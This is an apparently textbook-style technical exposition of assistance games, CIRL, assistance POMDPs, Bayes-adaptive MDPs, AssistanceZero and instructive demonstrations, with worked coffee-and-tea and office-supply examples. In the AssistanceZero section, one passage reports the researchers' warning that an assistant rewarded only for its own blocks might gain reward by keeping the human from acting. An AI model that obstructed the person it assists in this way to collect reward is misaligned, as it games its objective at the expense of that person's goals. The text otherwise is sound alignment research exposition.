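The first factor describes the person and the second describes the world. θ itself never changes. The best value R can achieve from state s with belief b is

V(s, b) = max Σ_θ b(θ) Σ π(aᴴ | s, θ) [ r(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) + γ Σₛ′ T(s, aᴴ, aᴿ, s′) V(s′, b′) ]

where the maximum is over R's actions and the second sum is over H's. This is the coordinator's equation with a given policy π in place of the decision rule δ. R therefore chooses only among its own actions, which avoids the coordinator's very large action set. The problem can still be very hard, since the hidden-goal MDP is a turn-taking version of it and is PSPACE-complete over short horizons.

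*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) calls this problem an assistance POMDP and credits the equivalence to a 2020 paper by Shah and colleagues.

### The human policy as the likelihood

When R sees H take action aᴴ, it updates its belief as in the hidden-goal MDP, with θ in place of the goal:

b′(θ) = b(θ) π(aᴴ | s, θ) / Σₖ b(k) π(aᴴ | s, k)

As in the coordinator's update, the transition probability T has no effect. The likelihood, meaning the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis, is here H's policy, so R cannot interpret H's actions without assuming something about H.

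For example, suppose R considers coffee and tea equally likely and sees H touch the tea tin. The table shows what R should conclude about three different people:

| H's habit | Touches the tea tin if she wants tea | Touches it if she wants coffee | R's belief that she wants tea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches for the tin she wants | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Clears away the tin she doesn't want | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
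| Touches whichever tin is nearer | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that many IRL algorithms perform this kind of update, each for a different assumed human policy.

### How long to watch

The POMDP also determines when R should stop watching and act. Suppose H is equally likely to want coffee or tea, and R can watch her glance at the tins before fetching one. Each glance falls on the tin she wants with probability 0.8, independently of the others. The reward is 1 for fetching the right tin, −1 for fetching the wrong one, and −0.1 for each glance R waits for, with no discounting.

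If R acts at once, it picks the right tin half the time and earns 0 on average. After seeing H glance at one tin, R believes with probability 0.8 that H wants that tin. Fetching it earns 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average, or 0.5 after the 0.1 penalty for waiting.

If R waits for exactly two glances, they agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. R's belief then rises to 0.64/0.68, or 0.94, and fetching the tin they indicate earns 0.88. The glances disagree with probability 0.32, which returns the belief to 0.5 and makes either tin worth 0. The average is 0.68 × 0.88 = 0.6, the same as after one glance, but the second wait subtracts another 0.1, so the value is 0.4.

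The second glance has no value because it can't improve R's decision. If it agrees with the first, R fetches the tin it would have fetched anyway. If it disagrees, R has no reason to prefer either tin, so it loses nothing by keeping its original choice. The second glance changes R's belief, but information has value only when some possible result would make a different action strictly better.

This reasoning assumes that R must act after the second glance. If R can keep watching, the second glance is useful after all, because R can stop when the two agree and look again when they don't:

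| R's plan | Chance of fetching the right tin | Average cost of waiting | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| One glance | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Two glances | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Three glances | 0.896 | 0.3 | 0.49 |
| Watch until one tin is two glances ahead | 0.94 | 0.29 | 0.59 |

The last plan is the best response to this H if she keeps glancing for as long as R watches. An assistant that looked only one glance ahead would never find it. After the first glance, it would calculate that waiting for one more would gain it nothing and lose it 0.1, so it would act and get 0.5. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes the same weakness in methods that estimate the value of information only one step ahead.

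### When the human's policy depends on history

So far, H's action has depended only on the current state and θ. Under the 2016 definition, it can also depend on everything that has happened. Suppose H's first glance falls on the right tin with probability 0.8, and she then keeps looking at the same tin. Her later glances give R no new information, so its belief that this is the right tin should stay at 0.8. An assistant that treated five glances as independent would raise that belief above 0.999.

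The remedy is to add the memory that H's policy uses, m, to the state. The policy becomes π(aᴴ | s, m, θ) and the full state becomes (s, m, θ). In the example, m is the tin she looked at first. R saw her look at it, so R knows m, and θ is still the only hidden part of the state. If H's memory includes something private, such as a decision she made before R arrived, m is hidden too and R needs a joint belief over m and θ. In the worst case, m is the whole history, and the number of possible states grows exponentially with the number of rounds.

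Laidlaw and colleagues define H's policy as a function of s and θ alone, and cite the 2016 paper for the claim that some optimal human policy has this form. Corollary 1 of that paper is weaker, because it also lets H's action depend on R's belief. The difference can matter. Suppose H wants one of four drinks and can only nod or shake her head, and the state records neither her gestures nor the round. If her gesture is a fixed function of s and θ, she repeats it in every round, and R can only learn which of two groups her drink is in. If her gesture can also depend on R's belief, her first gesture can narrow the four drinks to two and her second can identify the one she wants.

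With this kind of dependence, R has nothing extra to track, because it already plans over its own belief. But that belief must match the one H assumes R has.

In experiments, Laidlaw and colleagues found that a model with memory predicted people's actions better than one without. They add that such a model can also represent a mixture of people. Given enough of someone's actions, it can in effect infer her skill level and adjust its predictions.

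### When the assistant does not know the policy

The same device works when R knows the human policy only in part. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (De Peuter and Kaski, 2022) studies an assistant that gives advice while H decides what to do. R knows neither H's reward function nor the biases that might lead her to reject good advice. With ψ as a parameter for those biases, the human policy is π(aᴴ | s, aᴿ, θ, ψ), where aᴿ is the advice, and R keeps a joint belief over θ and ψ. A suggestion that every kind of person would accept reveals little about H, so R may do better to suggest something that different people would react to differently.

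In simulations of planning a day trip and managing a stock of products, an assistant that inferred H's biases outperformed one that ignored them. However, De Peuter and Kaski cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that one cannot always infer both rewards and biases from observations.

Suppose R doesn't know whether H wants coffee or tea, or whether she is responsive or habitual. If responsive, she makes the drink she wants with probability 0.9. If habitual, she makes coffee with probability 0.9 whatever she wants. R gives equal probability to the four combinations of habit and preference. If H makes coffee one morning, R's belief that she wants coffee rises to 0.64. If she makes coffee every morning for a year, it rises only to 2/3. This is because she is equally likely to make coffee under three of the four combinations, and in one of those three she wants tea.

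### Bayes-adaptive decision processes

Planning over a world state and a belief is older than assistance games. In *Optimal learning*, Duff (2002) considered an agent that must learn how the world works while it collects reward. He combined the state of the world and the agent's information about the world into a single "hyperstate". In the resulting model, the Bayes-adaptive MDP, an optimal policy is one that does best on average over the environments the agent might be in.

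In the standard version, the agent knows the reward function but not the transition probabilities. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* gives a definition for finite sets of states and actions. The agent keeps a table of counts φ, where φ(s, a, s′) is the number of times that action a has led from s to s′, plus a starting count that represents the prior. It estimates the probability of each next state by that state's share of the counts. Its best value is

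V(s, φ) = max [ r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ ( φ(s, a, s′) / Σₖ φ(s, a, k) ) V(s′, φ′) ]

Here the maximum is over actions, k runs over the possible next states, and φ′ is the table with one more count for the transition that occurred. Suppose a robot doesn't know how often a door opens when pushed, and starts with a count of 1 for "opens" and 1 for "sticks", which gives a probability of 1/2 that the door opens. If the door opens, the counts become 2 and 1 and the probability rises to 2/3. Besides possibly getting the robot through, trying the door has value because the new counts help the robot choose its route later. The equation includes this value through φ′, just as R's equation includes the value of watching H through b′.

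*Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (Guez, Silver and Dayan, 2012) points out that such an agent can't expect to do better than one that knows the dynamics from the start. Similarly, R can't expect to do better than an assistant that knows which tin H wants. That assistant would earn 1, compared with 0.59 for the best plan above.

### What counts as evidence

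To compare the two models exactly, let θ stand for everything the agent doesn't know and write out every kind of evidence it might receive:

b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) × P(s′ | s, a; θ) × P(r | s, a; θ) × π(aᴴ | s, θ)

The sign ∝ means the results must still be rescaled to add up to 1. The three factors after b(θ) are the probabilities of the observed transition, the observed reward and the human's action. A standard Bayes-adaptive agent uses only the transition. If it also has to learn the reward function, it uses the reward too, as in *Bayes Adaptive Monte Carlo Tree Search for Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024). R uses only the human's action, since R knows how the world works and never sees the reward.

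The two models become more similar if the notation changes so that the next state includes H's latest action. Her policy is then part of the transition probabilities, and R is an agent with partly unknown dynamics, where the unknown part is H's policy. The models still differ in their rewards, because the reward in R's problem depends on θ and R cannot observe that reward.

A robot has to push a door to find out whether it sticks, but R can learn what H wants just by watching her. R learns nothing about her preferences from bringing her tea unless she reacts.

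The agents also differ in whether they can correct a wrong model. The robot may start with a poor estimate of how often the door sticks, but it sees the result of every push, so its estimate approaches the true frequency. R sees H's actions but never sees θ, so it can't count how often she glances at the tin she wants. Suppose R assumes that 80% of her glances fall on the right tin, when in fact 80% fall on the wrong one. If she wants coffee, 80% of her glances will fall on the tea. R expects this of someone who wants tea, so more glances will make it more confident in the wrong answer.

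### Hidden parameters and mixed observability

Two other models lie between the Bayes-adaptive MDP and the general POMDP. Doshi-Velez and Konidaris (2013), in *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes*, describe families of tasks that differ in a few hidden parameters, such as swinging bats of different weights and lengths. The parameters are drawn at random at the start of each task and stay fixed until it ends, and the agent knows when a new task begins. They affect only the dynamics, because the agent's goal is always to swing the bat. An agent that has used many bats only has to identify a few numbers for a new one, instead of learning every transition probability again.

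Doshi-Velez and Konidaris name two assumptions that make their model narrower than a POMDP: each task is an ordinary MDP once the parameter is known, and the parameter doesn't change during the task. Both hold for R's problem when H's policy depends only on s and θ. However, the parameter in R's problem also affects the reward, which the original model rules out. *Generalized Hidden Parameter MDPs Transferable Model-based RL in a Handful of Trials* (2020) removes that restriction, and De Peuter and Kaski use this generalized form for their advice-giving assistant.

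A mixed-observability MDP divides the state into a part the agent sees and a part it doesn't. The household helper in *NOPA* uses this form, with the person's goal as the hidden part. Unlike θ in a CIRL game, the goal can change during the task. The agent needs a belief only over the hidden part, so with 1,000 world states and ten goals, it tracks ten probabilities instead of 10,000.

| Model | Hidden quantity | What it affects | Evidence |
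|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes-adaptive MDP | Transition probabilities, sometimes rewards | The dynamics, sometimes the reward | Transitions, sometimes rewards |
| Hidden-parameter MDP | A few numbers, fixed for each task | The dynamics, and in the generalized form the reward | Transitions, sometimes rewards |
| Mixed-observability MDP | Any part of the state, which may change | Anything | Whatever the designer specifies |
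| Assistance POMDP | θ, which is fixed | H's actions and the reward | H's actions |

The models are similar enough that an algorithm for one can be adapted to the other. Guez and colleagues' planning method draws one possible world from the agent's current belief, simulates an episode in it, and repeats this many times. It then averages the results to estimate each action's value, without applying Bayes' rule at every step of the search. De Peuter and Kaski adapted the method to assistance by also drawing a reward function and a set of biases for each simulated episode.

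### AssistanceZero and 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals

Most earlier experiments with assistance games had at most about ten possible values of θ. Laidlaw and colleagues built a much larger game in a version of Minecraft, where players place and break blocks. H sees the plan of a house and R doesn't. The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations with ten types of block, counting air, and there are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. Each correct change to the grid earns 1 and each incorrect one loses 1.

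The researchers first had to choose a human policy, so they recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions, half with an experienced player as assistant. Because the researchers had assigned the houses, they knew θ for every recorded action, although an assistant never knows θ while it is helping. They compared eight models of H. A model trained purely to maximize reward built far too fast, completing 79% of a house in three minutes, while people completed 25%. The model they chose, which combines imitation of the recordings with some planning, completed 26%.

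With H fixed, R's task was an assistance POMDP. An assistant trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, hardly helped H. Early in training, most of its guesses were wrong and lost reward, so it learned to build little or nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues also tried rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks. They warn that this no longer solves the assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain reward by keeping H from acting first.

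The paper's own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates prediction from action. A neural network predicts H's next action and the type of block that belongs at each location. The block predictions take 11,000 probabilities, whereas an exact belief would need one for every possible house. A tree search then uses the network's predictions to choose R's action.

Working alone, the chosen human model completed 90% of a house with 245 actions. With AssistanceZero's help, it completed 93% with 179 actions, and the assistant built about a quarter of the house. An assistant trained to imitate the experienced player saved only four actions. Laidlaw and colleagues then tested the assistants with real people, who needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the human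 expert.

### What a best response guarantees

If πᴿ is a best response to πᴴ, no other policy for R has a higher expected return with that human, given the prior over θ. Approximate methods such as AssistanceZero are designed to find a best response, but there is no proof that the policies they produce are optimal in this sense.

The guarantee does not extend to a different human. Suppose R has time to see only one of H's glances and fetches the tin she looks at, which is the best response if 80% of her glances fall on the right tin. This plan earns 0.5 with her, but −0.1 with someone who glances at random and −0.7 with someone who looks at the wrong tin 80% of the time. With this last person, R would do best to fetch the other tin, which earns 0.5. Experiments are therefore needed to find out how well an assistant works with people it was not designed for. Laidlaw and colleagues trained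 an assistant for each of their eight human models and tested it with all the others. In most pairings, the human model completed at least as much of the house as it did alone, and with fewer actions.

A best response may also achieve less than the team could, as when H filled the kettle without tapping the tin she wanted. When H's glances are only 80% reliable, R can earn at most 0.59, whatever its policy. If H looked steadily at the tin she wanted, R would need only one glance and would earn 0.9.

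## Inverse reinforcement learning as a special case

In the last example, H could raise the best achievable reward by looking steadily at the tin she wanted. No change in R's policy could have done this. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) limits the achievable reward in a similar way, because it assumes that H is an expert who ignores R. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model IRL within their game framework and prove that in some games H would not choose to behave this way, even if she knew that R was running an IRL algorithm.

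### The apprenticeship game

In apprenticeship learning, a person demonstrates a task, and a machine then has to do that task or a similar one without her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this as a CIRL game with a learning phase, in which H and R take turns acting, and a deployment phase, in which R acts alone. The shared payoff includes the rewards from both phases, so H may gain by giving up some reward during learning if this lets R earn more during deployment.

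Their example concerns office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1 and only H knows it. R starts with a uniform belief, meaning that it considers every value in this range equally likely. Each player acts once:

1. H makes two staples, one of each, or two paperclips.
2. R sees what H made, then makes 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips.

R can produce far more than H, so what she makes matters mainly for what it tells R.

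Turn-taking fits the original definition if the game ignores the action of the player whose turn it isn't. In *EA : Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Drieux, Goldszal and Rabasse get the same effect by adding an action that does nothing and requiring each player to choose it outside their own phase. The definition lets R act during the learning phase, but in both of the 2016 paper's examples R only watches.

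### Acting on the average reward

R learns nothing new about θ during deployment, because H has stopped acting and R never observes the reward. R's best policy in this phase is to act as if θ were equal to the mean of its belief (Theorem 2 of the 2016 paper).

The theorem holds because the value of a policy is linear in the rewards. The value is a sum over states, in which each state's reward counts in proportion to how often the policy is expected to visit that state, with later visits discounted. These proportions depend on the policy and the environment but not on θ. R can therefore average the rewards first and calculate the value afterwards:

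Σ_θ b(θ) V(π, r_θ) = V(π, r̄), where r̄ = Σ_θ b(θ) r_θ

Here r_θ is the reward function for a given θ, and V(π, r) is the value of policy π under reward function r. The left side is R's objective, and the right side is the value of π in an ordinary MDP with a known reward function. Ramachandran and Amir proved this in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007) and also showed that the best policy for r̄ has the smallest expected shortfall relative to an assistant that knows the true reward.

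In the office example, suppose the mean of R's belief is m. Then 90 staples are worth 90(1 − m) on average, 50 of each are worth 50, and 90 paperclips are worth 90m. R should make only staples if m is below 4/9, only paperclips if m is above 5/9, and 50 of each in between.

The mean can be a value to which R assigns zero probability. Suppose R gives probability 0.4 to θ = 0, 0.3 to θ = 0.8 and 0.3 to θ = 1. The mean is 0.54, so R should make 50 of each, which is worth 50. If R acted on the most probable value, θ = 0, it would make 90 staples, which are worth 41.4 on average.

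Theorem 2 refers to the mean of θ, whereas Ramachandran and Amir's result refers to the mean of the reward function. The two agree when the reward is linear in θ, as it is for paperclips and staples, but can differ otherwise. Suppose θ is the number of sugar lumps H wants in her tea, which is equally likely to be 0 or 2, and the reward is 1 for exactly the right number and 0 for any other. The mean of θ is 1, but if R added one lump it would always earn 0. Under the mean reward function, adding no lumps or two lumps is worth 0.5 and adding one is worth 0, so for rewards like this one R needs the mean of the reward function.

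The theorem also applies only once the assistant has stopped receiving evidence. If it acted on its mean belief while H was still glancing at the tins, it would have no reason to wait for another glance.

### Inverse reinforcement learning as a best response

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write πᴱ for the policy of a human who gives expert demonstrations. On her turn, she maximizes her own immediate reward and takes no account of what R will learn. If H follows πᴱ, R's best response in an apprenticeship game has two steps:

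1. During the learning phase, R uses πᴱ as the likelihood to update its belief about θ.
2. During deployment, R follows the best policy for the mean of that belief.

The first step is IRL in its Bayesian form, and the second follows from Theorem 2. IRL therefore appears in the game as R's best response to one particular human policy. (If R also has turns in the learning phase, this result specifies only what it should believe at that stage, not what it should do.)

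Ramachandran and Amir explicitly assume that H, the expert, is trying to maximize reward and is not, for example, exploring her environment. They also assume that her policy never changes in response to earlier actions and observations. A teacher violates the second assumption when she stops repeating something the learner has already understood. Their likelihood allows for mistakes because it is the Boltzmann formula with Q-values for the expert's task. In the game, using this likelihood is the best response to a noisy expert.

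Older IRL methods match the scheme less exactly because they select a single reward from the region that fits the demonstration. The region corresponds to what R should believe if H follows πᴱ, but R's best response would average over it. Ramachandran and Amir prove that Ng and Russell's algorithm amounts to choosing the most probable reward under a particular prior, provided that the expert's policy is optimal and fully known. In their experiments with randomly generated decision problems of 10 to 1,000 states, averaging over rewards led to much better policies than Ng and Russell's algorithm did.

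### Solving the paperclips-and-staples game

Suppose first that H gives expert demonstrations. Two staples are worth 2(1 − θ) to her, one of each is worth 1, and two paperclips are worth 2θ. She therefore makes two staples if θ is below 0.5 and two paperclips if it is above. At exactly 0.5, all three choices are worth 1, and in the paper she makes one of each.

If R sees two staples, it concludes that θ lies somewhere between 0 and 0.5. The mean is 0.25, so R makes 90 staples. If it sees two paperclips, it makes 90 paperclips by the same reasoning. If it sees one of each, it concludes that θ is exactly 0.5 and makes 50 of each.

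The totals below are arithmetic from these definitions, not figures from the paper. The item H prefers is worth 0.75 on average, so her two items are worth 2 × 0.75 = 1.5 and R's 90 items are worth 90 × 0.75 = 67.5. The pair of policies therefore earns 69 on average.

Now suppose H knows how R will respond. Each of her three choices leads to a known combined output: 92 staples, 51 of each, or 92 paperclips. These are worth 92(1 − θ), 51 and 92θ. The table compares the first two for several values of θ:

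| θ | H makes two staples, R makes 90 | H makes one of each, R makes 50 of each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 73.60 | 51 |
| 0.40 | 55.20 | 51 |
| 0.445 | 51.06 | 51 |
| 0.45 | 50.60 | 51 |
| 0.49 | 46.92 | 51 |

H is indifferent where 92(1 − θ) = 51, which gives θ = 41/92, or about 0.446. By symmetry, the other cut-off is 51/92, or about 0.554. Between these cut-offs, H should make one of each, although an expert would do so only at θ = 0.5.

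At θ = 0.49, for instance, she gives up 0.02 of immediate reward by making one of each, worth 1, instead of two staples, worth 1.02. R then makes 50 of each, worth 50, instead of 90 staples, worth 45.9. At θ = 0.445, R's mixed batch would be worth only 0.05 more than 90 staples, and H would have to give up 0.11 to get it, so she makes two staples and R makes 90.

The improvement applies only when θ falls between the cut-offs, which happens with probability 10/92, or about 11%. The average gain in that range is 2.5, so the overall gain is 25/92 and the pair earns about 69.27.

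R has no reason to change its policy in response. If H makes two staples, θ is now below 41/92, with a mean of about 0.22, so R still makes 90 staples. If H makes one of each, θ now lies between the cut-offs, with a mean of 0.5, so R still makes 50 of each. The new pair of policies is therefore person-by-person optimal, though the game has other equilibria.

### Theorem 3 and the size of the gain

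Theorem 3 generalizes from this example. If br(π) stands for the other player's best response to π, the theorem says that there are apprenticeship games in which

br(br(πᴱ)) ≠ πᴱ

R's best response to an expert demonstrator is to use IRL, but H's best response to IRL may not be expert demonstration. When it isn't, expert demonstration and IRL are not person-by-person optimal together, so they can't be an optimal policy pair.

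The office example is enough to prove the theorem, which is only that such games exist. Some games have no such gap. If R's only options were to make 90 staples or 90 paperclips, it would only need to know which H preferred. Expert demonstration already reveals that, so H would gain nothing by departing from it.

The office example is a stronger argument against IRL than its gain of about 0.4% suggests, because there was very little to gain. If R had known θ from the start, and H had made whatever was worth most to her, the total would have been about 69.28. H's single action captures nearly all of the difference between 69 and this total.

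H would have much more reason to teach if R could make 60 of each item instead of 50. Expert demonstration would still earn 69, because R would still make 90 of one item after seeing two of that item. But H would now make one of each whenever θ was between 31/92 and 61/92, and the total would rise to about 71.4. The gain is nine times as large as before because R's mixed batch is useful for more values of θ and is worth more each time. This small example establishes that expert demonstration is sometimes the wrong choice for H, but it can't show how much reward that choice would lose in realistic tasks.

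### Generating instructive demonstrations

When each player has three actions, one can find H's best response by checking every possibility. For a longer demonstration, H would have to plan over the world state, θ and R's changing belief, which means solving another large POMDP. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose a shortcut for rewards that are weighted sums of features, r(s; θ) = φ(s) · θ.

The shortcut relies on how R learns. An assistant that takes H for an expert can aim to reproduce the feature totals it saw in her demonstration, as in Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. H should then show it totals that are worth reproducing. She chooses the path τ that maximizes

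φ(τ) · θ − η ‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

φ(τ) lists the feature totals along the path, so the first term is the reward H collects while demonstrating. The vector φ_θ lists the feature totals that R would expect on average from someone with the true θ. The second term penalizes a path for differing from that average, and η sets the penalty's weight relative to the reward. At η = 0, the rule gives an expert demonstration.

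For example, suppose a grid has two good spots, worth 1 and 0.9 per step, and H has eight steps. Staying at the better spot for all eight steps earns 8, with feature totals of (8, 0). Spending four steps there, one step moving and three at the other spot earns 6.7, with totals of (4, 3). If φ_θ is also (4, 3) and η is 0.1, the first path scores 8 − 0.1 × 25 = 5.5 and the second scores 6.7, so H should visit both spots. If η were 0.01, the first path would score 7.75 and H should stay at the better spot.

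The average φ_θ covers many possible paths, so it can include the second spot even though the best single path avoids it. Drieux and colleagues had to fill in how to calculate this average themselves, and they use the best paths from every starting cell. For someone who starts near the second spot, the best path may be to stay there.

Squared distance stands in for R's regret compared with an assistant that knows θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that this regret would be the correct measure but takes a lot of computation. Drieux and colleagues add that the formula suits only IRL algorithms that match feature totals, and some do not.

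### The 2016 experiment

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the formula on a simulated robot that moves around a grid. H steers the robot for the first half of the time while R observes, then R takes over. According to Hadfield-Menell's dissertation, R starts its half in a random cell, so it may need to know about more than the best place.

Each feature measures closeness to a particular point on the grid. Both players know where these points are, but only H knows their weights, which are drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. Negative weights mark points to avoid. R uses maximum-entropy IRL, which assumes that a path's probability grows exponentially with its reward. R estimates the weights by matching the features of the demonstration.

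The researchers compared expert demonstrations with instructive ones from the formula, using either 3 or 10 features. They drew 500 random sets of weights and tried both kinds of demonstration on each. They chose η by cross-validation before the game began.

In the example in "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning", the expert moves directly to the point with the highest reward and stays there, so R learns little besides where that point is. The instructive path visits both areas of high reward, and R's estimate of the reward is much closer to the truth.

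They used three measures, and lower is better for all of them. The main one is regret. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Here it compares the distributions over paths that result from the true and estimated rewards. The third is the distance between the true and estimated rewards.

| Measure | 3 features, expert | 3 features, instructive | 10 features, expert | 10 features, instructive |
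|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | 11.3 | 0.2 | 16.1 | 4.3 |
| KL divergence | 5.53 | 0.1 | 6.2 | 2.4 |
| Distance between rewards | 9.7 | 1.0 | 15.3 | 13.3 |

Instructive demonstrations did better on every measure, reducing regret by 98% with 3 features and by 73% with 10. Hadfield-Menell reports that the differences on all measures were significant (p < 0.0001).

The 2016 paper describes the gap in regret as especially large with 10 features, but the gap is nearly the same with 10 features (11.8) as with 3 (11.1). On the other two measures, the gap is larger with 3 features. The dissertation interprets these results as evidence that a reward with fewer parameters is easier to teach, which fits the figures better than the 2016 paper's description.

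With 10 features, R's estimate of the reward hardly improved, but its regret fell by almost three quarters. R evidently learned enough to choose good paths without learning most of the weights.

R still used ordinary IRL and did not model H as a teacher. From her trip to the second spot, it correctly inferred that she valued that spot. The same algorithm would draw the wrong conclusion from the walk to the coffee cupboard. The experiment therefore tests only teaching that ordinary IRL can interpret, not an assistant that expects H to teach. Such an assistant might learn more from the same path.

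Drieux and colleagues repeated the comparison in a student project that has not been peer reviewed. They used a 10 × 10 grid, eight steps for each player and 50 runs. Instructive demonstrations generally led to better estimates, but the results varied widely, especially for regret. Drieux and colleagues call their results less conclusive than the original ones. The 2016 paper was published without code, so some of the difference may come from how they implemented the experiment.

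### How rational the assistant expects the human to be

R's interpretation of a path also depends on β, the rationality it attributes to H. Hadfield-Menell measured regret at different values of β when H gives instructive demonstrations, and found it lowest at an intermediate value.

The reasons are the same as in the example of coffee, tea and water. At β = 0, R learns nothing from H's path, and at a very high β it can't distinguish between weights that share the same best path. In the grid with two good spots, an H who finds the second spot almost as good as the first may have the same best path as one who finds it worthless. If R allows for some deviation from that path, it can treat a visit to the second spot as evidence that H values it. A designer who wants H to be able to teach should therefore not assume that H is perfectly rational, even if she is.

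### Incentives and real demonstrators

A program given θ and R's learning method generated all the demonstrations in the experiment, and no people took part. The results therefore concern what a well-informed human would have reason to do, not what people actually do.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues predict from Theorem 3 that experienced users of apprenticeship systems will give demonstrations that help the machine learn quickly, even when this earns less immediate reward. If they are right, designers who assume expert demonstrations would have a false model of their users, and the paper notes that inaccurate assumptions about users are a notorious source of software bugs.

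The prediction requires users to understand the machine fairly well. The survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) suggests that, for more complicated robots, people may find it easier to demonstrate a task nearly optimally than to teach it optimally. An optimal teacher has to think about both the task and how the robot learns. Hadfield-Menell also acknowledges in his dissertation that game theory does not predict human behaviour perfectly.

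Poor teaching can be worse than none. Suppose H tries to tell R as much as possible about θ in the office example. She does this best by dividing the range evenly among her three actions, so she makes two staples if θ is below 1/3, one of each item if it is between 1/3 and 2/3, and two paperclips if it is above 2/3. R always narrows θ to a third of the range, but it makes 50 of each item in many cases where 90 of one would be better for H. The pair earns about 68.1, which is 0.9 less than with expert demonstrations. This loss is more than three times what H could have gained by teaching perfectly.

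## Optimal policy pairs, equilibria and the coordination problem

In the office example, H gains by making one of each item only if R responds with 50 of each. She was assumed to know that it would, but the definition of the game covers only what the players can do, see and earn, not how either comes to expect a particular policy from the other. Game theorists use several solution concepts, or conditions that policies must meet to count as a solution, which differ in how much they assume about these expectations.

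### Four solution concepts

From weakest to strongest, the concepts are:

- Best response: R's policy earns at least as much with H's policy as any other policy for R would. H's policy can be anything.
- Nash equilibrium: each policy is a best response to the other. In a common-payoff game, this is the same as person-by-person optimality.
- Perfect Bayesian equilibrium: each policy is also a best response from every point in the game onwards, including points that the two policies never reach. R must have a belief at each point, and the belief must follow Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies.
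- Optimal policy pair: no other pair earns more.

Perfect Bayesian equilibrium addresses a weakness of Nash equilibrium, which allows a player to respond badly to an action that never happens because the response doesn't affect the value. Suppose H always makes one of each item, whatever θ is, and R responds with 50 of each, for a total value of 51. If H made two of the same item, R would toss a coin to choose between making 90 staples and 90 paperclips. The coin toss is worth 45 on average for any θ, so H could get at most 47 on average by making two of the same item. R can't gain by changing its policy either, because it never has to toss the coin. The pair is therefore a Nash equilibrium, although making 50 of each would always be worth 5 more than the coin toss. No belief about θ makes the coin toss R's best choice, so the pair is not a perfect Bayesian equilibrium.

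Bayes' rule doesn't determine what R should believe after H does something her policy never prescribes, so the definition allows R any belief in that case. This freedom can allow poor policy pairs to be equilibria. In the kettle example, R saves H 4 steps by fetching the right tin, and H can use one step to tap a tin. Suppose H never taps and R always fetches coffee, even if she were to tap the tea. They save 2 steps on average. H would gain nothing by tapping because R ignores it, and R has no taps to learn from. Fetching coffee after a tap on the tea tin is R's best response if R believes that a person who taps it probably wants coffee, which the definition permits.

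The players would do better if H tapped the tea tin when she wanted tea and R took no tap to mean coffee. They would then save 4 steps on coffee days and 3 on tea days, or 3.5 on average. This policy pair is optimal, and so is the reverse, in which H taps only for coffee.

Every optimal pair is a Nash equilibrium. Let (πᴴ\*, πᴿ\*) be optimal. If H alone switches to πᴴ, the result is still a pair of policies, so V(πᴴ, πᴿ\*) ≤ V(πᴴ\*, πᴿ\*). The same holds if R alone switches.

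An optimal pair may include a foolish response by R to an action H never takes. The designer can replace that response with a sensible one without changing the pair's value. If the replacement gave H a reason to change her behaviour, the new pair would have a higher value than an optimal pair, which is impossible. At least one optimal pair is therefore also a perfect Bayesian equilibrium.

### Committing first

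Suppose H could announce her policy and stick to it, and R then chose a best response. Both players want the same total, so H would choose the policy that leads to the highest value:

max over πᴴ of [ max over πᴿ of V(πᴴ, πᴿ) ] = max over all pairs of V(πᴴ, πᴿ)

The order of the two maximizations makes no difference, so R would reach the same value by committing first. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues express this in economic terms. In games of common interest, the optimal equilibrium is also each player's Stackelberg equilibrium, the outcome that player would choose if it committed first. The argument depends on the shared payoff and would fail if, for example, R earned a commission on coffee.

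In practice, R can commit more easily than H. H would have to commit to a rule covering every θ she might have. R's policy is a program that its designer can fix and publish, and H then only has to pick the best action for the θ she actually has. This works if she reads the published policy and believes R will follow it. The designer also has to find the best policy to publish, and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues cite proofs that computing an optimal equilibrium is intractable in general, even when the players' interests coincide.

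### The office game with the code reversed

The converse fails in the office game, as it did for the friends in the town. In the 2016 paper's equilibrium, H makes two staples when she wants staples. Suppose instead that R interprets her actions the opposite way, responding to two staples with 90 paperclips, to two paperclips with 90 staples, and to one of each with 50 of each. The figures below are calculated from the rules of the game and are not results from the paper.

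With this R, H's three choices are worth:

- two staples: 2(1 − θ) + 90θ = 2 + 88θ
- one of each: 51
- two paperclips: 2θ + 90(1 − θ) = 90 − 88θ

H should make two paperclips if θ is below 39/88 (about 0.443), two staples if θ is above 49/88 (about 0.557), and one of each in between. An H who wants paperclips therefore makes staples. R's reading is now correct, because it can infer from two staples that θ is above 49/88, with a mean of about 0.78, and its best response is to make 90 paperclips. Neither player can gain by changing policy alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. It is also perfect Bayesian, because H uses all three actions and Bayes' rule therefore determines R's belief after each one.

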